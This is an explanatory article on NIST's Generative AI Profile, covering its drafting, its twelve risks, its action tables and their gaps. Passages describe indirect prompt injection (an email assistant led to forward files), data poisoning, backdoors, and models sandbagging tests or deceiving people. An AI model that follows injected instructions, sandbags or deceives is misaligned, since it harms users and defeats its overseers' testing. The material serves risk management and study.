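# NIST AI 600-1: the Generative AI Profile of the AI Risk Management Framework

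## What is the Generative AI Profile, and how was it written?

NIST AI 600-1, usually called the Generative AI Profile, is a voluntary guide to managing the risks of generative AI, meaning models that produce text, images, audio, video or other content. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) released it on 26 July 2024. It describes twelve risks, ranging from confidently stated falsehoods to help with making weapons, and proposes just over 200 actions that organisations can take against them. NIST wrote it to carry out an executive order from President Biden, which President Trump revoked in January 2025.

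NIST published *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework: Generative Artificial Intelligence Profile* in 2024. The main title comes from a more general publication, the AI Risk Management Framework (AI RMF) of January 2023, and the profile is hard to understand without it.

### The AI RMF and its profiles

NIST is part of the US Department of Commerce and develops measurements, tools and technical standards. It is a nonregulatory agency, according to Reuters' *US to launch working group on generative AI, address its risks* (2023), so its AI guidance is voluntary unless a law, a contract or an employer requires it.

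The AI RMF divides the work of managing AI risk into four functions: Govern, Map, Measure and Manage. Each function contains numbered outcomes, called subcategories, that an organisation should reach. For example, a hospital might want a chatbot to summarise patient records. Under Govern, the hospital decides who is responsible for the chatbot, which laws apply and how much risk it will tolerate. Under Map, it writes down what the chatbot is for, who will use it, and how likely and how serious each possible effect is. Under Measure, it picks metrics for the most significant risks first, tests the summaries in conditions like those on its wards, and records whatever it cannot measure. Under Manage, it reduces each risk, transfers it to someone else, avoids it or accepts it. It also needs a way to switch the chatbot off, and a way to tell the people affected when something goes wrong.

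NIST defines risk as a combination of an event's probability and the severity of its consequences. A chatbot that misspells street names every day may therefore pose less risk than one that leaves out a drug allergy once a year. The profile gives no formula or scale for combining the two. NIST also concedes that risk is hard to estimate, because outsiders can see little of the training data and the science of measuring AI is immature. Each organisation has to weigh the result against its own risk tolerance.

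A profile applies the AI RMF to one setting, use or technology, based on the user's requirements, risk tolerance and resources. NIST calls this one "cross-sectoral" because the same generative models serve many industries. Cross-sectoral profiles cover activities that sectors have in common, and NIST's examples are the use of large language models, cloud services and acquisition. One of the suggested actions is to set minimum performance thresholds before approving a system for deployment. The profile does not specify those thresholds, which would be hard to do in a text meant for hospitals, banks and advertising agencies alike.

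The profile covers a little less than its title suggests. The executive order defined generative AI as any model that emulates its input data to generate synthetic content. In the profile, NIST mostly uses the term for generative foundation models, which are large models trained on broad data and adaptable to many tasks.

### From working group to final text

The project began before the executive order. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo announced a Public Working Group on Generative AI on 22 June 2023, according to a summary by the law firm Akin Gump, *National Institute of Standards and Technology Launches New AI Working Group*. The group was first to gather information on how organisations could use the AI RMF for generative AI, and then to support NIST's testing and evaluation work. Its members were volunteers with technical expertise from the private and public sectors, and NIST ran the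 group through a virtual workspace.

By the following April the group had more than 2,500 members, according to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Department of Commerce Announces New Actions to Implement President Biden’s Executive Order*. That figure counts everyone who joined, whether or not they did any work. In the final document's acknowledgements, NIST thanks the group as a whole and names eight staff members and guest researchers.

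Biden issued Executive Order 14110, on safe, secure and trustworthy AI, on 30 October 2023, four months after the group's launch. Section 4.1(a)(i)(A) directed the Secretary of Commerce, acting through NIST's director, to develop a companion to the AI RMF for generative AI. This gave a mandate and a timetable to work that volunteers had already begun. NIST's page on the assignment, *Develop a companion resource to the AI Risk Management Framework*, describes the working group's profile as support for it, which NIST would combine with responses to a public request for information.

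The responses came in early February 2024, before there was a draft to read. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2024) objected to the short comment period, warning that "haste can lead to sloppy and ill-informed policy developments". It and other business associations had asked in January for 60 more days. The Center for American Progress (2024), a progressive think tank, wanted the companion to incorporate the White House's Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights and to set out separate responsibilities for the developers of AI models and the organisations that deploy them. NIST partly met the second request. The final profile lists relevant roles, such as AI development or AI deployment, under each group of actions, but leaves each organisation to work out which actions apply to it.

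NIST published the draft on 29 April 2024, with three others written under the same order. *NIST Unveils Draft Guidance Reports Following Biden's AI Executive Order* (Miller, 2024) quotes Helen Toner of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, who called the effort "really quite heroic" for an agency so short of money and staff. Toner saw the drafts as a start on a shared vocabulary, and did not think they were comprehensive or that NIST meant them to be.

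The public had until 2 June to comment on the draft. The formal notice in the Federal Register (2024) only came out on 7 May, which left 26 days for anyone who learned of it that way. NIST's Editorial Review Board approved the final text on 25 July, less than eight weeks after comments closed, and NIST released it the next day, 270 days after the order.

### The four primary considerations

NIST limited the working group to four themes, which it calls the primary considerations: governance, content provenance, pre-deployment testing and incident disclosure.

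*Governance* means an organisation's policies and oversight for its AI systems. Much of NIST's advice here is to reuse what already exists. A company that sorts its AI systems into risk tiers can put generative systems into the same tiers, or revise the tiers if the new risks do not fit. Governance also covers suppliers, since many organisations buy or embed models built by others. For those models, NIST recommends ordinary procurement tools, such as due diligence, service-level agreements and requests for lists of software components.

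*Content provenance* is information about where a piece of content came from and how it was changed. The related actions involve techniques such as watermarks and cryptographic signatures, and include measuring their error rates.

NIST writes that current methods of *pre-deployment testing* may be inadequate, unsystematic or poorly matched to the conditions in which people will use a system. For instance, passing a professional licensing exam does not show that a model is reliable in that profession. NIST suggests supplementing laboratory tests with structured feedback from outside: focus groups and surveys, field tests with real users, and red-teaming, in which people deliberately try to make a system fail.

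*Incident disclosure* means reporting failures to others. One suggested action is for organisations to set the minimum contents of an incident report, such as the system involved, the date, a description, the impact and who was affected.

NIST states that the suggested actions "primarily address these considerations", and the tables reflect this emphasis. The AI RMF subcategory Measure 2.2 is about evaluations that involve human subjects, yet the first two of its four actions deal with content provenance. Another action is to study cases in which a human operator overrides a system's decision, but only to determine whether the override had to do with content provenance. Only four actions in the whole document are labeled for environmental impacts. The number of actions for a risk is therefore not a reliable sign of how serious NIST thought the risk was, because it partly reflects the working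 group's agenda. NIST acknowledges the gap and says that it may later add the AI RMF subcategories it left out.

### What changed between the draft and the final version

The largest change was in length. The U.S. Department of Commerce said the April draft had 13 risks and more than 400 actions. NIST's July announcement, *Department of Commerce Announces New Guidance, Tools*, gave 12 risks and just over 200 actions for the final version. The tables in the final text contain 212 actions: 58 under Govern, 39 under Map, 72 under Measure and 43 under Manage. Some later summaries, including one by a law firm, mistakenly give the draft's figure of 400 for the final version.

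The cut may be smaller than it looks, because some of the remaining actions contain several steps. GV-6.2-003, which covers incidents involving suppliers' technology, has six parts, including naming who is responsible for the response, rehearsing the plan and checking it against data protection law. If NIST merged some actions as well as deleting others, the work expected of an organisation fell by less than half.

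The number of risks probably didn't fall from 13 in the draft to 12 in the final version, and the department's 13 looks like a miscount. Two law firms summarised the draft, Hogan Lovells in *Mitigating Generative AI Risks* and Hunton in *NIST Generative AI Profile Highlights Actions for Addressing Data Protection Risks*, and both counted 12. Miller wrote of ten categories, but two entries in that list each combine two names, so it also contains 12.

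NIST renamed some of the risks and shifted their boundaries between the draft and the final version. "CBRN weapons information" (chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear) became "CBRN Information or Capabilities". "Toxicity, Bias, and Homogenization" became "Harmful Bias and Homogenization", and "Dangerous or Violent Recommendations" became "Dangerous, Violent, or Hateful Content", so hate speech seems to have moved from the bias risk to the violence risk. A footnote in the final text still uses the old name for the violence risk, apparently by oversight.

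For anyone trying to apply the profile, the removal of the "foundational" label matters more. According to Miller, the draft used this label to mark the minimum set of actions for managing generative AI risk. The final version has half as many actions, but NIST doesn't indicate where a small team should begin.

At least one action also became weaker. *NIST AI RMF Generative AI Use Case Profiles*, a guide to the draft by the company Holistic AI, quotes an action to disclose the use of generative AI to end users. The draft listed it under Govern 1.1, the subcategory on legal requirements. In the final version, that subcategory has a single action, on complying with applicable law. Disclosure moved to the Map function, which advises organizations to "consider disclosing" the use of generative AI "in relevant contexts", after weighing the risk, the audience and how often the notices would appear.

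### What the commenters wanted

NIST (2024) lists more than 80 submissions on the draft. They came from Amazon, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, the American Bankers Association, Queer in AI, a group of state attorneys general led by Tennessee's, and several organisations that work on extreme risks from AI, including METR, Apollo Research and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, among others. Garcia (2024), writing for the consumer advocacy group Public Knowledge, strongly supported NIST's open and consensus-driven approach.

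The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC, 2024), a civil society group, questioned the profile's basic design. It recommended that NIST treat the risks of generative AI as extensions of the general AI risks already in the AI RMF, and organise them around who suffers harm and how. EPIC took the same view of synthetic content. NIST kept its separate list of risks "unique to or exacerbated by" generative AI, but tied each one to the AI RMF's characteristics of trustworthy AI, such as safety or privacy. It also reminded readers that the AI RMF's general advice already applies to generative systems. These steps meet EPIC's concern about continuity, but the final list is not organised around harms to people, since it mixes harms with causes and areas of law.

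The Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research organisation, proposed sorting the risks into categories to make the list easier to act on. Its *Comments on NIST's Draft Profile on Generative AI* suggested grouping them, for example, by the stage of a system's life at which they arise or by the actors involved. NIST had asked for advice on how to categorise the risks. The final text includes a scheme in a footnote, which separates malfunctions of the model, misuse by people and effects on society at large. NIST took this scheme in part from a British-led scientific report on AI safety and called it "one possible way" to categorise the risks. The main list remains in alphabetical order.

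Trade bodies had more specific requests. The Professional Services Council, which represents federal contractors, asked for new terms in the glossary and for alignment with memorandum M-24-10, the White House budget office's rules on how federal agencies use AI (PSC, 2024). In response to the first request, NIST promised to publish a glossary online. The memorandum does not appear in the risk descriptions or the action tables.

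BSA (2024), a trade association of software companies, put copyright first among its requests for the profile, urging NIST to enable the full legal use of data, including copyrighted works, for training AI systems. NIST did not take a side in the legal dispute. It wrote that intellectual property risks may arise where a use is not fair use, and that the courts and other legal forums were still debating how copyright applies. The profile's actions lean slightly away from BSA's position. One advises organisations to take "reasonable measures" to review training data for intellectual property and, "where appropriate", to remove it.

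## What are the twelve risks, and does the list hold up?

NIST gives each of the twelve risks a short definition and up to a page of description. The table below condenses both. The last column gives each risk's category (technical, misuse or ecosystem) under the optional grouping in the profile's footnote 5.

| Risk | What it covers, with a mechanism or example from the profile | Group |
|---|---|---|
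| CBRN Information or Capabilities | Easier access to knowledge or designs for chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. A language model could help someone without scientific training to make sense of public information. | Misuse |
| Confabulation | False content stated with confidence. A wrong summary of a patient's records could lead a doctor to the wrong diagnosis. | Technical |
| Dangerous, Violent, or Hateful Content | Threats, incitement, hate speech, and advice on self-harm or crime. Users can get past a model's restrictions by manipulating their prompts, known as jailbreaking. | Technical |
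| Data Privacy | Leaks and misuse of personal data. Models can repeat details from their training data, or infer a private fact by combining several sources. | All three |
| Environmental Impacts | Energy use and emissions. Training one language model can cause the same carbon emissions as 300 return flights between New York and San Francisco. | Ecosystem |
| Harmful Bias or Homogenization | Stereotyped or unequal outputs, and outputs that are too alike. Image generators show too few women and members of racial minorities when users ask for CEOs or judges. | Technical |
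| Human-AI Configuration | Trusting a system too much, avoiding it without good reason, treating it as human, or becoming emotionally attached to it. Over-reliance can grow as systems become more reliable. | Misuse |
| Information Integrity | Easier production of false or misleading content. A synthetic image of an explosion at the Pentagon briefly caused a drop in the stock market. | Misuse |
| Information Security | Easier hacking, malware and phishing, and new ways to attack AI systems themselves, such as planting instructions in text that a model will read. | Misuse |
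| Intellectual Property | Unauthorised copying of protected works, and exposure of trade secrets. A model may reproduce copyrighted passages from its training data. | Ecosystem |
| Obscene, Degrading, and/or Abusive Content | Synthetic child sexual abuse material, and intimate images of adults without their consent. Several common training datasets contained hundreds of known abuse images. | Misuse |
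| Value Chain and Component Integration | Poorly vetted data, models or software from suppliers. When a product combines many outside components, its owner may struggle to trace a fault to any one of them. | Technical |

The groups overlap, as NIST admits, and Data Privacy is in all three. Some other placements are odd. Human-AI Configuration comes under misuse, although a nurse who trusts a chatbot too much is not abusing it. Information Integrity also comes only under misuse, though its description covers honest mistakes as well as deliberate deception. A company that gave technical risks to its engineers and misuse to its security team could end up with nobody looking for accidental misinformation.

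### How four of the risks arise

Confabulation follows from how language models produce text. A model repeatedly predicts the next token (a word or part of a word) and adds it to the text. Training makes these predictions match the statistical patterns of the training data, and no step checks whether the resulting sentence is true. If a lawyer asks for a precedent, the model can supply two party names, a court and a year in the right format because it has processed many citations. The citation will probably be correct if the real case appears often in the training data, but the model may produce a plausible citation even if it doesn't.

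NIST therefore calls confabulation a "natural result" of the way these models work. The profile's reference list includes a 2024 paper by Kalai and colleagues, *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*. The problem matters most for long, open-ended answers and for subjects that need expertise or context. A model can also supply reasoning or sources for a wrong answer, which makes the answer more persuasive. The definition also covers output that departs from the prompt or contradicts what the model wrote earlier. In images, audio and video, made-up content is often what the user wants.

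Confabulated text becomes an Information Integrity problem once people pass it on. NIST takes this idea from a 2022 White House research roadmap, which describes information as trustworthy when readers can tell fact from opinion, see what is uncertain and trace the information to its source. False content can spread by accident (misinformation) or because someone intends to deceive (disinformation). A propagandist can use a model to write different messages for different demographic groups, or to impersonate real people. Generated images can spread on social media even if they aren't realistic. Over time, people may also stop trusting genuine evidence.

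Information Security covers both attacks that use AI and attacks on AI. NIST wrote in 2024 that language models could already find some vulnerabilities and write code to exploit them. Attacks on AI include prompt injection, in which someone supplies text that makes a system behave in ways its owner did not intend. An attacker can type the text directly into the system or plant it where the system will find it. For example, an email assistant might forward the user's files because an incoming message contains an instruction to do so. Security researchers have used such indirect injections to steal proprietary data and run malicious code remotely. Attacks on AI also include data poisoning, in which an attacker tampers with a model's training data to change how the model behaves.

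NIST described CBRN weapons mostly as a future risk. Much of the relevant biological and chemical knowledge is already public, and the concern is that a language model could help an untrained person analyse and combine it. In the studies NIST cited, including work by OpenAI and the think tank RAND, language models gave "minimal assistance" beyond a search engine in planning a biological attack. Anyone making a weapon would still need expertise, materials and infrastructure, so the effect of AI depends on which of these people are unable to get. NIST thought that specialised design tools, trained on biological or chemical data, might help more than text-based models.

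### Why NIST left out speculative risks

NIST limited the list to risks with an "existing empirical evidence base." It left out speculative risks from more advanced systems and said future updates could add more risks.

The CBRN entry shows how loosely NIST applied this rule. The studies behind it found little effect, and NIST conceded that existing tools lacked some of the capabilities it described. NIST apparently included the risk simply because researchers had studied it.

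Li, Bickersteth and colleagues (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI*, argue for concentrating on risks that have already caused real-world harm. They say these harms are likely to continue and can accumulate into worse ones, for instance to democracy or the environment. They accept that some work on existential risks is essential for long-term planning. Concentrating on observed harms also suits NIST's definition of risk, since it is hard to estimate the probability of something nobody has observed. And a hospital with a small compliance team can do little about a purely theoretical danger.

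The case against the rule comes from a group at the University of California, Berkeley, that wrote its own profile for developers of large general-purpose models. In *AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models*, Barrett, Newman and colleagues (2025) advise developers to track important risks even when nobody can yet measure them, such as the risk that developers have specified a model's objectives wrongly. They also quote the AI RMF, under which development and deployment should stop safely where "catastrophic risks are present". Waiting for evidence makes least sense for such risks, because a catastrophe might be the first clear evidence of them.

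NIST softened the rule a little in its suggested actions, which include documenting risks an organisation cannot measure and setting up a process to identify new ones. Each organisation has to work out for itself what those risks might be.

### How the list compares with reported incidents

Li and colleagues also examined which harms have occurred. They combined two public collections, the AI Incident Database and the AIAAIC Repository, and kept the 499 incidents in which generative AI was at fault. Two researchers coded each incident by hand, recording the type of output, who was harmed, up to two harms, and every contributing failure. They practised on a random tenth of the cases, then worked independently and settled disagreements by discussion. Where a report left the outcome unclear, they assumed the worst. For example, when a chatbot convinced its user to have a dog put down, they treated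 the decision as a mistake.

Harms to people's autonomy were the most common. Many involved impersonation, such as fraudsters using deepfakes of senior executives to trick companies. Malicious use contributed to 198 incidents, about 40% of the total. Problematic collection or use of data contributed to 86, undisclosed or unwelcome use of AI to 80, and hallucination to 56. Most incidents harmed people who had not used the system.

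The twelve risks only partly fit these results. Impersonation has no entry of its own. NIST mentions it under Information Integrity, but puts sexual deepfakes under Obscene, Degrading, and/or Abusive Content and the imitation of someone's voice or likeness under Intellectual Property. An organisation working through the list could treat these as three separate problems, even though they largely involve the same technique.

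The list also lacks a harm that Li and colleagues call "overburdening ecosystems". Several magazines, for example, closed their online submission portals after poor AI-generated work overwhelmed their editors. Other incidents involved more than one of NIST's risks. When false citations reached a court, for example, the model had invented them (Confabulation) and the user had failed to check them (Human-AI Configuration).

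The incident data do provide a reason to list the risks of generative AI separately, as NIST did. EPIC had argued that these risks are extensions of general AI risks and that NIST should present them that way. But an earlier analysis by Velázquez and colleagues, of 639 incidents involving all kinds of AI, found mostly non-malicious harm to the person using the system, while Li and colleagues found the reverse for generative AI.

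The counts are a weaker guide to how common each harm is. Li and colleagues warn that sensational cases such as deepfakes may be overreported, while employees may hide their unauthorised use of chatbots and companies have little incentive to publish faults they find in testing. Both databases record single events, so gradual harms hardly appear in them. For instance, AI's resource demands contributed to only three recorded incidents. The databases also cannot be used to test NIST's decision to exclude speculative risks, because they contain only past events.

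### Later evidence on biological and cyber risks

Since 2024, researchers have run more tests of uplift, which is how much better people perform with a model than with the internet alone. The results differ between computer work and laboratory work.

Language models greatly improve novices' performance on biology tasks done at a computer. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang 2026) compared two groups of novices on eight sets of tasks relevant to biosecurity, some of which took up to 13 hours. Novices with language models were 4.16 times more accurate than those with only the internet (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). They also outperformed experts on three of the four task sets for which expert scores existed. The models alone often did better than the novices using them, so the novices were not getting the most out of them. Almost 90% of participants reported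 little difficulty getting sensitive information despite the models' safeguards.

Laboratory results are less clear. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) describes a small study in which one more participant finished the work with ChatGPT than with the internet alone, too small a difference to mean much. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) reports an eight-week randomised trial that Active Site ran with 153 novices. The trial's five tasks modelled making a virus from a known genetic sequence. Overall success rates did not differ significantly between novices with and without LLM assistance.

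Some people took this as a sign that hands-on skill is the main barrier. In November 2026, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans suggested in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* that another reason was the models' often bad advice. Their team, from RAND and the biosecurity organisation SecureBio, went back to the participants' chat transcripts and notebooks. In one task, participants had to choose the right pieces of DNA on a computer and then join them in the laboratory. The original analysis credited 56 people in the AI group with the right choice, and only 12 of them (21%) succeeded in joining the pieces. But many had requested several pieces and then used the wrong ones. Only 29 people made their final attempt with the right pieces and the right method, so the success rate for the hands-on step could be as high as 41%.

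Rodriguez and colleagues found that 2026 models no longer make several of these mistakes, and expect that future trials could find more uplift. That is plausible, but nobody in the trial used a 2026 model. The 29 who chose correctly may also have been more capable than the other participants, in which case better advice would help the others less than one would expect from the 41%.

So "minimal assistance" is out of date for biology done at a computer, and may soon be out of date for laboratory work. NIST's other remark, that the effect of AI depends on which barrier stops people, has held up better. The laboratory studies investigate which barrier that is.

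Developers have also begun to test what models can do without a novice using them. Turner's *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) describes the biology tests in OpenAI's safety report on its GPT-6.2 models. In one test, a model estimates how likely an experiment is to support a hypothesis, and OpenAI checks the estimates against 21 unpublished results from seven academics. Another measures how much of a simulated laboratory workflow the model can carry out on its own. The search-engine comparison that NIST relied on in 2024 would miss abilities like these. NIST is now working on better methods. Its *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) is a call for comments on a first draft of guidance, open until 22 February 2027.

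The passage on cyberattacks is harder to prove wrong, because NIST described AI's offensive abilities as already real but did not estimate their size. The definition of Information Security includes "automated discovery and exploitation of vulnerabilities", which is broad enough to cover a system that attacks without human help. In the fuller description, NIST pictured future AI tools as "co-pilots" that tell a human attacker how to evade detection or gain more access. Without an estimate, a security team cannot tell from the passage whether to expect slightly more phishing or a different kind of attacker.

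### Agents, deception and loss of control

Autonomous agents, which carry out tasks over many steps without a person directing each one, appear only once in the profile, in a list of security threats. NIST did not discuss what happens when an organisation's own agent deletes the wrong files or spends money by mistake.

NIST gave deception slightly more space, under Confabulation. It said that a model might falsely claim to be human, and called the extent to which models can deceive people an emerging area of study. This treats deception as a type of false output and leaves out the possibility that a model misleads people in pursuit of a goal. The evidence rule does not fully explain the brief coverage, since the profile's reference list includes Park and colleagues' 2024 survey of examples of AI deception.

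Loss of control is not among the twelve risks. NIST does suggest that organisations make sure they can deactivate their systems, but links that action to Information Security and to Value Chain and Component Integration.

Barrett and colleagues cover both subjects. Their factors for severe or catastrophic harm include a model's ability to manipulate or deceive people, and the loss of understanding and control of a system in the real world. The January 2025 version, which also borrows actions from NIST's profile, says more about several other risks that NIST's list lacks:

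- sandbagging, in which a model performs below its real ability during tests for dangerous capabilities
- situational awareness, meaning a model's knowledge of its own circumstances, such as whether it is undergoing a test
- disruption of the economy and the labour market, which NIST mentions in its introduction to the risks but does not list as one
- backdoors (hidden ways to trigger bad behaviour) that developers may be unable to remove; NIST lists backdoors as a security threat, but does not discuss whether anyone can remove them

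Sandbagging, when a model underperforms on purpose, complicates NIST's rule for selecting risks. Much of the evidence about what models can do comes from tests, so a model that sandbagged would make a real danger look speculative.

The two documents have different readers, which explains part of the gap. Barrett and colleagues write mainly for developers of the largest models, who can test for sandbagging, while a bank that licenses a chatbot mostly cannot. But NIST also wrote for developers, and it suggests planning tests for dangerous capabilities before building "highly capable models". The Berkeley list is also incomplete, because Barrett and colleagues left agentic AI systems to a future version.

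## How do the suggested actions work, and can organisations use them?

NIST lists the suggested actions in tables, one for each of 49 AI RMF subcategories, with one action per row. In the action ID MS-2.5-003, for example, MS stands for the Measure function, 2.5 is the subcategory, and 003 means the third action under it. This action is to check the sources and citations in a system's outputs before release and during later monitoring. It is tagged Confabulation, one of the profile's twelve risks. Many actions have several tags.

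The heading of each table gives the outcome that the actions should help to reach. For Measure 2.5, the organisation has to show that its system is valid and reliable. A list of "AI Actor Tasks" below the rows gives the kinds of work for which the table is relevant. Those for Measure 2.5 are Domain Experts and TEVV (test, evaluation, validation and verification). The list applies to the whole subcategory, so readers can't use it to work out who should carry out which action.

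| Function | Subcategories | Actions | Actions tagged Confabulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Govern | 15 | 58 | 3 |
| Map | 9 | 39 | 0 |
| Measure | 16 | 72 | 10 |
| Manage | 9 | 43 | 5 |
| Total | 49 | 212 | 18 |

### Confabulation in a hospital

NIST devotes only one sentence to a tool that makes errors when summarising patients' records. Suppose a hospital wants to license a tool for this task and works through the actions tagged Confabulation.

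Under GV-1.3-002, the hospital sets minimum thresholds that the tool must meet before anyone approves its release. It might decide that at most 1 summary in 200 may contain a wrong drug dose. The profile has no guidance on how many summaries to check. To be about 95% confident that the true rate was below 1 in 200, doctors would need to check about 600 randomly chosen summaries and find no wrong dose. A tool with an error rate of exactly 1 in 200 would produce 600 summaries with no wrong dose only about 5% of the time (0.995^600 ≈ 0.05).

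MS-2.5-003, the check on sources and citations, works only if the tool links each statement to a place in the patient's record. A reviewer can then follow the links and find a dose that isn't in the record. The check won't reveal an allergy the tool left out, because the reviewer has no citation to follow.

Action MG-4.1-002 is to monitor the tool once it is in use, particularly for confabulation. Earlier tests are not enough, according to *LAAF* (Chaturvedi, Ahmad and colleagues, 2026), a review of research on who is accountable for language models' errors. Suppliers update their models after release, and customers change the prompts and data around them, so the system that someone inspected may not be the one running a week later. The hospital could ask doctors to recheck a sample of summaries every week and repeat the original test after each update.

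The suggested action MG-4.3-002 is to record errors, near-misses and negative impacts. A wrong dose that a pharmacist notices before the patient takes it is a near-miss, and the hospital will only learn of it if the pharmacist has somewhere to report it. Under MG-3.2-009, the hospital would then retrain or retire a model that performed outside its limits.

This sequence has a gap because no Map action has the Confabulation tag. A hospital that filtered the tables for that risk would find the tests but miss the earlier step of working out which errors matter most.

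It would also miss two of the most direct checks on a false summary, which are comparing outputs with known ground truth (MP-2.3-001) and using fact-checking techniques (MP-2.3-003). Both have only the Information Integrity tag. Chaturvedi and colleagues describe one way to make such a comparison. A reviewer or program scores how far a set of reference documents supports the claims in an answer, from 0 to 1, and flags any answer that scores below a chosen threshold. In their example, the references support three of four claims, so the answer scores 0.75, which is below the threshold of 0.85, and goes to a person for review. The hospital could use the patient's record as the reference. To find omissions, it would also have to look for important facts in the record that are absent from the summary.

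The actions listed under other risk tags in the Map tables do little to fill the gap on confabulation. Map 2.2 covers documenting a system's knowledge limits, which should be central to addressing confabulation. But its two actions deal with upstream data sources and external networks, and both mention content provenance.

### How the tags are spread

| Risk tag | Actions |
|---|---|
| Information Integrity | 73 |
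| Human-AI Configuration | 58 |
| Harmful Bias and Homogenization | 57 |
| Information Security | 51 |
| Value Chain and Component Integration | 36 |
| CBRN Information or Capabilities | 31 |
| Dangerous, Violent, or Hateful Content | 31 |
| Data Privacy | 29 |
| Intellectual Property | 28 |
| Confabulation | 18 |
| Obscene, Degrading, and/or Abusive Content | 14 |
| Environmental Impacts | 4 |

The counts add up to 430 tags, or about two per action. Information Integrity has by far the most, largely because content provenance was one of the working group's four themes. All 36 actions that contain the word "provenance" have the Information Integrity tag. Without them, that risk would have 37 actions, about as many as Value Chain and Component Integration.

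The four actions tagged with Environmental Impacts are all under Measure. An organisation can use them to estimate its energy and water consumption or check whether its carbon offsets work, but no action under Manage is tagged with this risk.

The tags are also unreliable as an index. Measure 2.10 is the subcategory on privacy risk, yet none of its three actions has the Data Privacy tag, not even the one on red-teaming a system for leaks of personal information. MS-1.1-009, on documenting any risk that an organisation can't measure, has only the Information Integrity tag. Another action has the tag "Civil Rights violations", which isn't one of the twelve risks. The wording of tags also varies. GV-1.3-007, on planning to halt development, is tagged "CBRN Information and Capability", so an exact search for the risk's official name would miss it. Users would do better to read the profile by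 subcategory than to filter a spreadsheet by risk.

### The strongest actions

Many of the actions consist of setting policies and keeping records, which a careful company might do anyway. A few could lead it to give up a product or reveal its mistakes.

Under GV-1.3-007, an organisation devises a plan to halt the development or deployment of a system that poses an unacceptable risk. Two Manage actions make this more practical. Under MG-2.4-004, the organisation sets specific criteria for switching a system off, and under MG-2.4-002 it decides how staff should pass an incident to the people in charge of risk once those criteria are met. GV-1.3-006 gives some examples of unacceptable risk, such as severe harm that is already occurring, but the organisation still decides what is unacceptable and could write an excellent plan without ever using it.

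GV-3.2-001 calls for policies on independent evaluation that is proportionate to the risks. NIST doesn't define "independent". Under Measure 1.3, internal experts can do regular assessments if they weren't front-line developers of the system. These experts may know the system better than an outsider, but they have the same employer as the developers whose work they assess. The only actor task listed for Govern 3.2 is AI Design, which is odd for a table about oversight.

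Action GV-2.1-005 is to protect whistleblowers who report, with reasonable belief, that their organisation is breaking the law, has already caused harm, or poses a risk to public safety that is "specific and empirically well-substantiated". The last condition is demanding. An employee who suspects a danger because the company has refused to test for it would have little evidence to offer. The same preference for established evidence kept speculative risks off NIST's list, but here it could discourage someone from producing the evidence.

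### The limits of testing before release

The go/no-go decision in GV-1.3-002 depends on tests that NIST acknowledges in Appendix A are weak. Besides its warning about professional exams, NIST says that attempts to jailbreak a model may not assess its reliability systematically. Many tests take place in laboratory conditions or on benchmark datasets, and the results may not carry over to real use, partly because small changes in a prompt's wording can change the output and people use the same model for very different purposes. Some benchmark datasets also contain wrong labels.

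So the hospital's 600 correct summaries of tidy test records might be weak evidence of accuracy on a busy ward, where doctors write their own prompts and the notes are full of abbreviations. The 95% confidence in the earlier calculation applies only to summaries like those in the test.

The outside feedback that NIST recommends includes field tests and red-teaming. Field tests with large groups of users can help estimate how often a harm will occur. Red-teaming is better for finding failures than for estimating how common they are, because the participants are trying to cause them. NIST says that the public, experts, a mix of the two, or people working with AI can do red-teaming, and that the quality of the results depends on the team's background. For example, security specialists might break the hospital's tool in many ways without noticing an implausible dose.

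Another action, MS-2.13-001, is to estimate the error in each metric and show that the metric captures the intended concept. If the hospital scores summaries by the share of claims that the record supports, it should check that low scores identify the summaries that would mislead a doctor. This is good advice, but it takes statistical skill that a small clinic is unlikely to have.

NIST says current methods can't precisely estimate risks to society as a whole or risks that build up over years. It offers its testing practices for use until better methods exist, and doesn't say how much testing is enough.

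### Are the actions too vague?

The main complaint about the actions is that they leave the hard decisions to the reader. Even before the draft came out, the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, asked NIST for more specific guidance, including recommended thresholds for responding to incidents that involve dangerous capabilities (*Response to the NIST RFI on Auditing, Evaluating, and Red-Teaming AI Systems*, 2024). The final profile leaves organisations to set these thresholds themselves.

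The profile also gives no order of priority, since the final version dropped the draft's "foundational" label. The Berkeley profile by Barrett and colleagues has a section on high-priority steps, so a developer with little time knows where to start.

In its introduction to the tables of suggested actions, NIST says that the right way to carry out an action depends on the risk, the system, the stage of the system's lifecycle and the people involved. It says organisations should decide which actions apply to them based on their circumstances and uses. Elsewhere it suggests putting resources where harm is most likely and most severe.

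This is a good answer on thresholds. Chaturvedi and colleagues similarly conclude that the threshold for their method of detecting false answers depends on how much harm a missed error does compared with a false alarm. In the hospital, a missed error could kill someone, while a false alarm takes up a few minutes of a doctor's time. An advertising agency would set its threshold much lower. NIST could still have explained how to choose a threshold, perhaps with a worked example.

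The differences between organisations are a less convincing reason for not setting priorities among the actions. Hospitals and advertising agencies differ, but the "foundational" label in the draft suggests that NIST once thought they could share a minimum set of actions.

The profile is weakest on the division of duties between developers and deployers. Deployers have only the lists of actor tasks to show which actions apply to them, and these lists can mislead. Action MS-2.6-002 is to assess a system's training data for bias, privacy violations, dangerous information and other problems. The actor tasks for that subcategory include AI Deployment but not AI Development, although a hospital that licenses a model will rarely see its training data. MS-2.9-001 includes gradient-based attribution, a technique for estimating which parts of the input influenced an output. This technique requires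 access to the model's internals, which the hospital probably won't have either.

Duties are easier to divide when guidance covers a narrower subject. NIST AI 800-1, a later NIST draft on the misuse of powerful foundation models, mainly addresses the models' initial developers and covers the roles of others in the supply chain separately.

Suggested action MG-3.2-008 is to use human moderation "where appropriate", in line with the organisation's own policies. It doesn't specify who should review an output, on what evidence, or with what authority to overrule it. Chaturvedi and colleagues reviewed 122 studies and found that researchers often call for human oversight without giving these details either. The hospital would have to decide whether a doctor must open the original record before relying on a summary, and whether there is time to do so.

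### Turning the actions into controls

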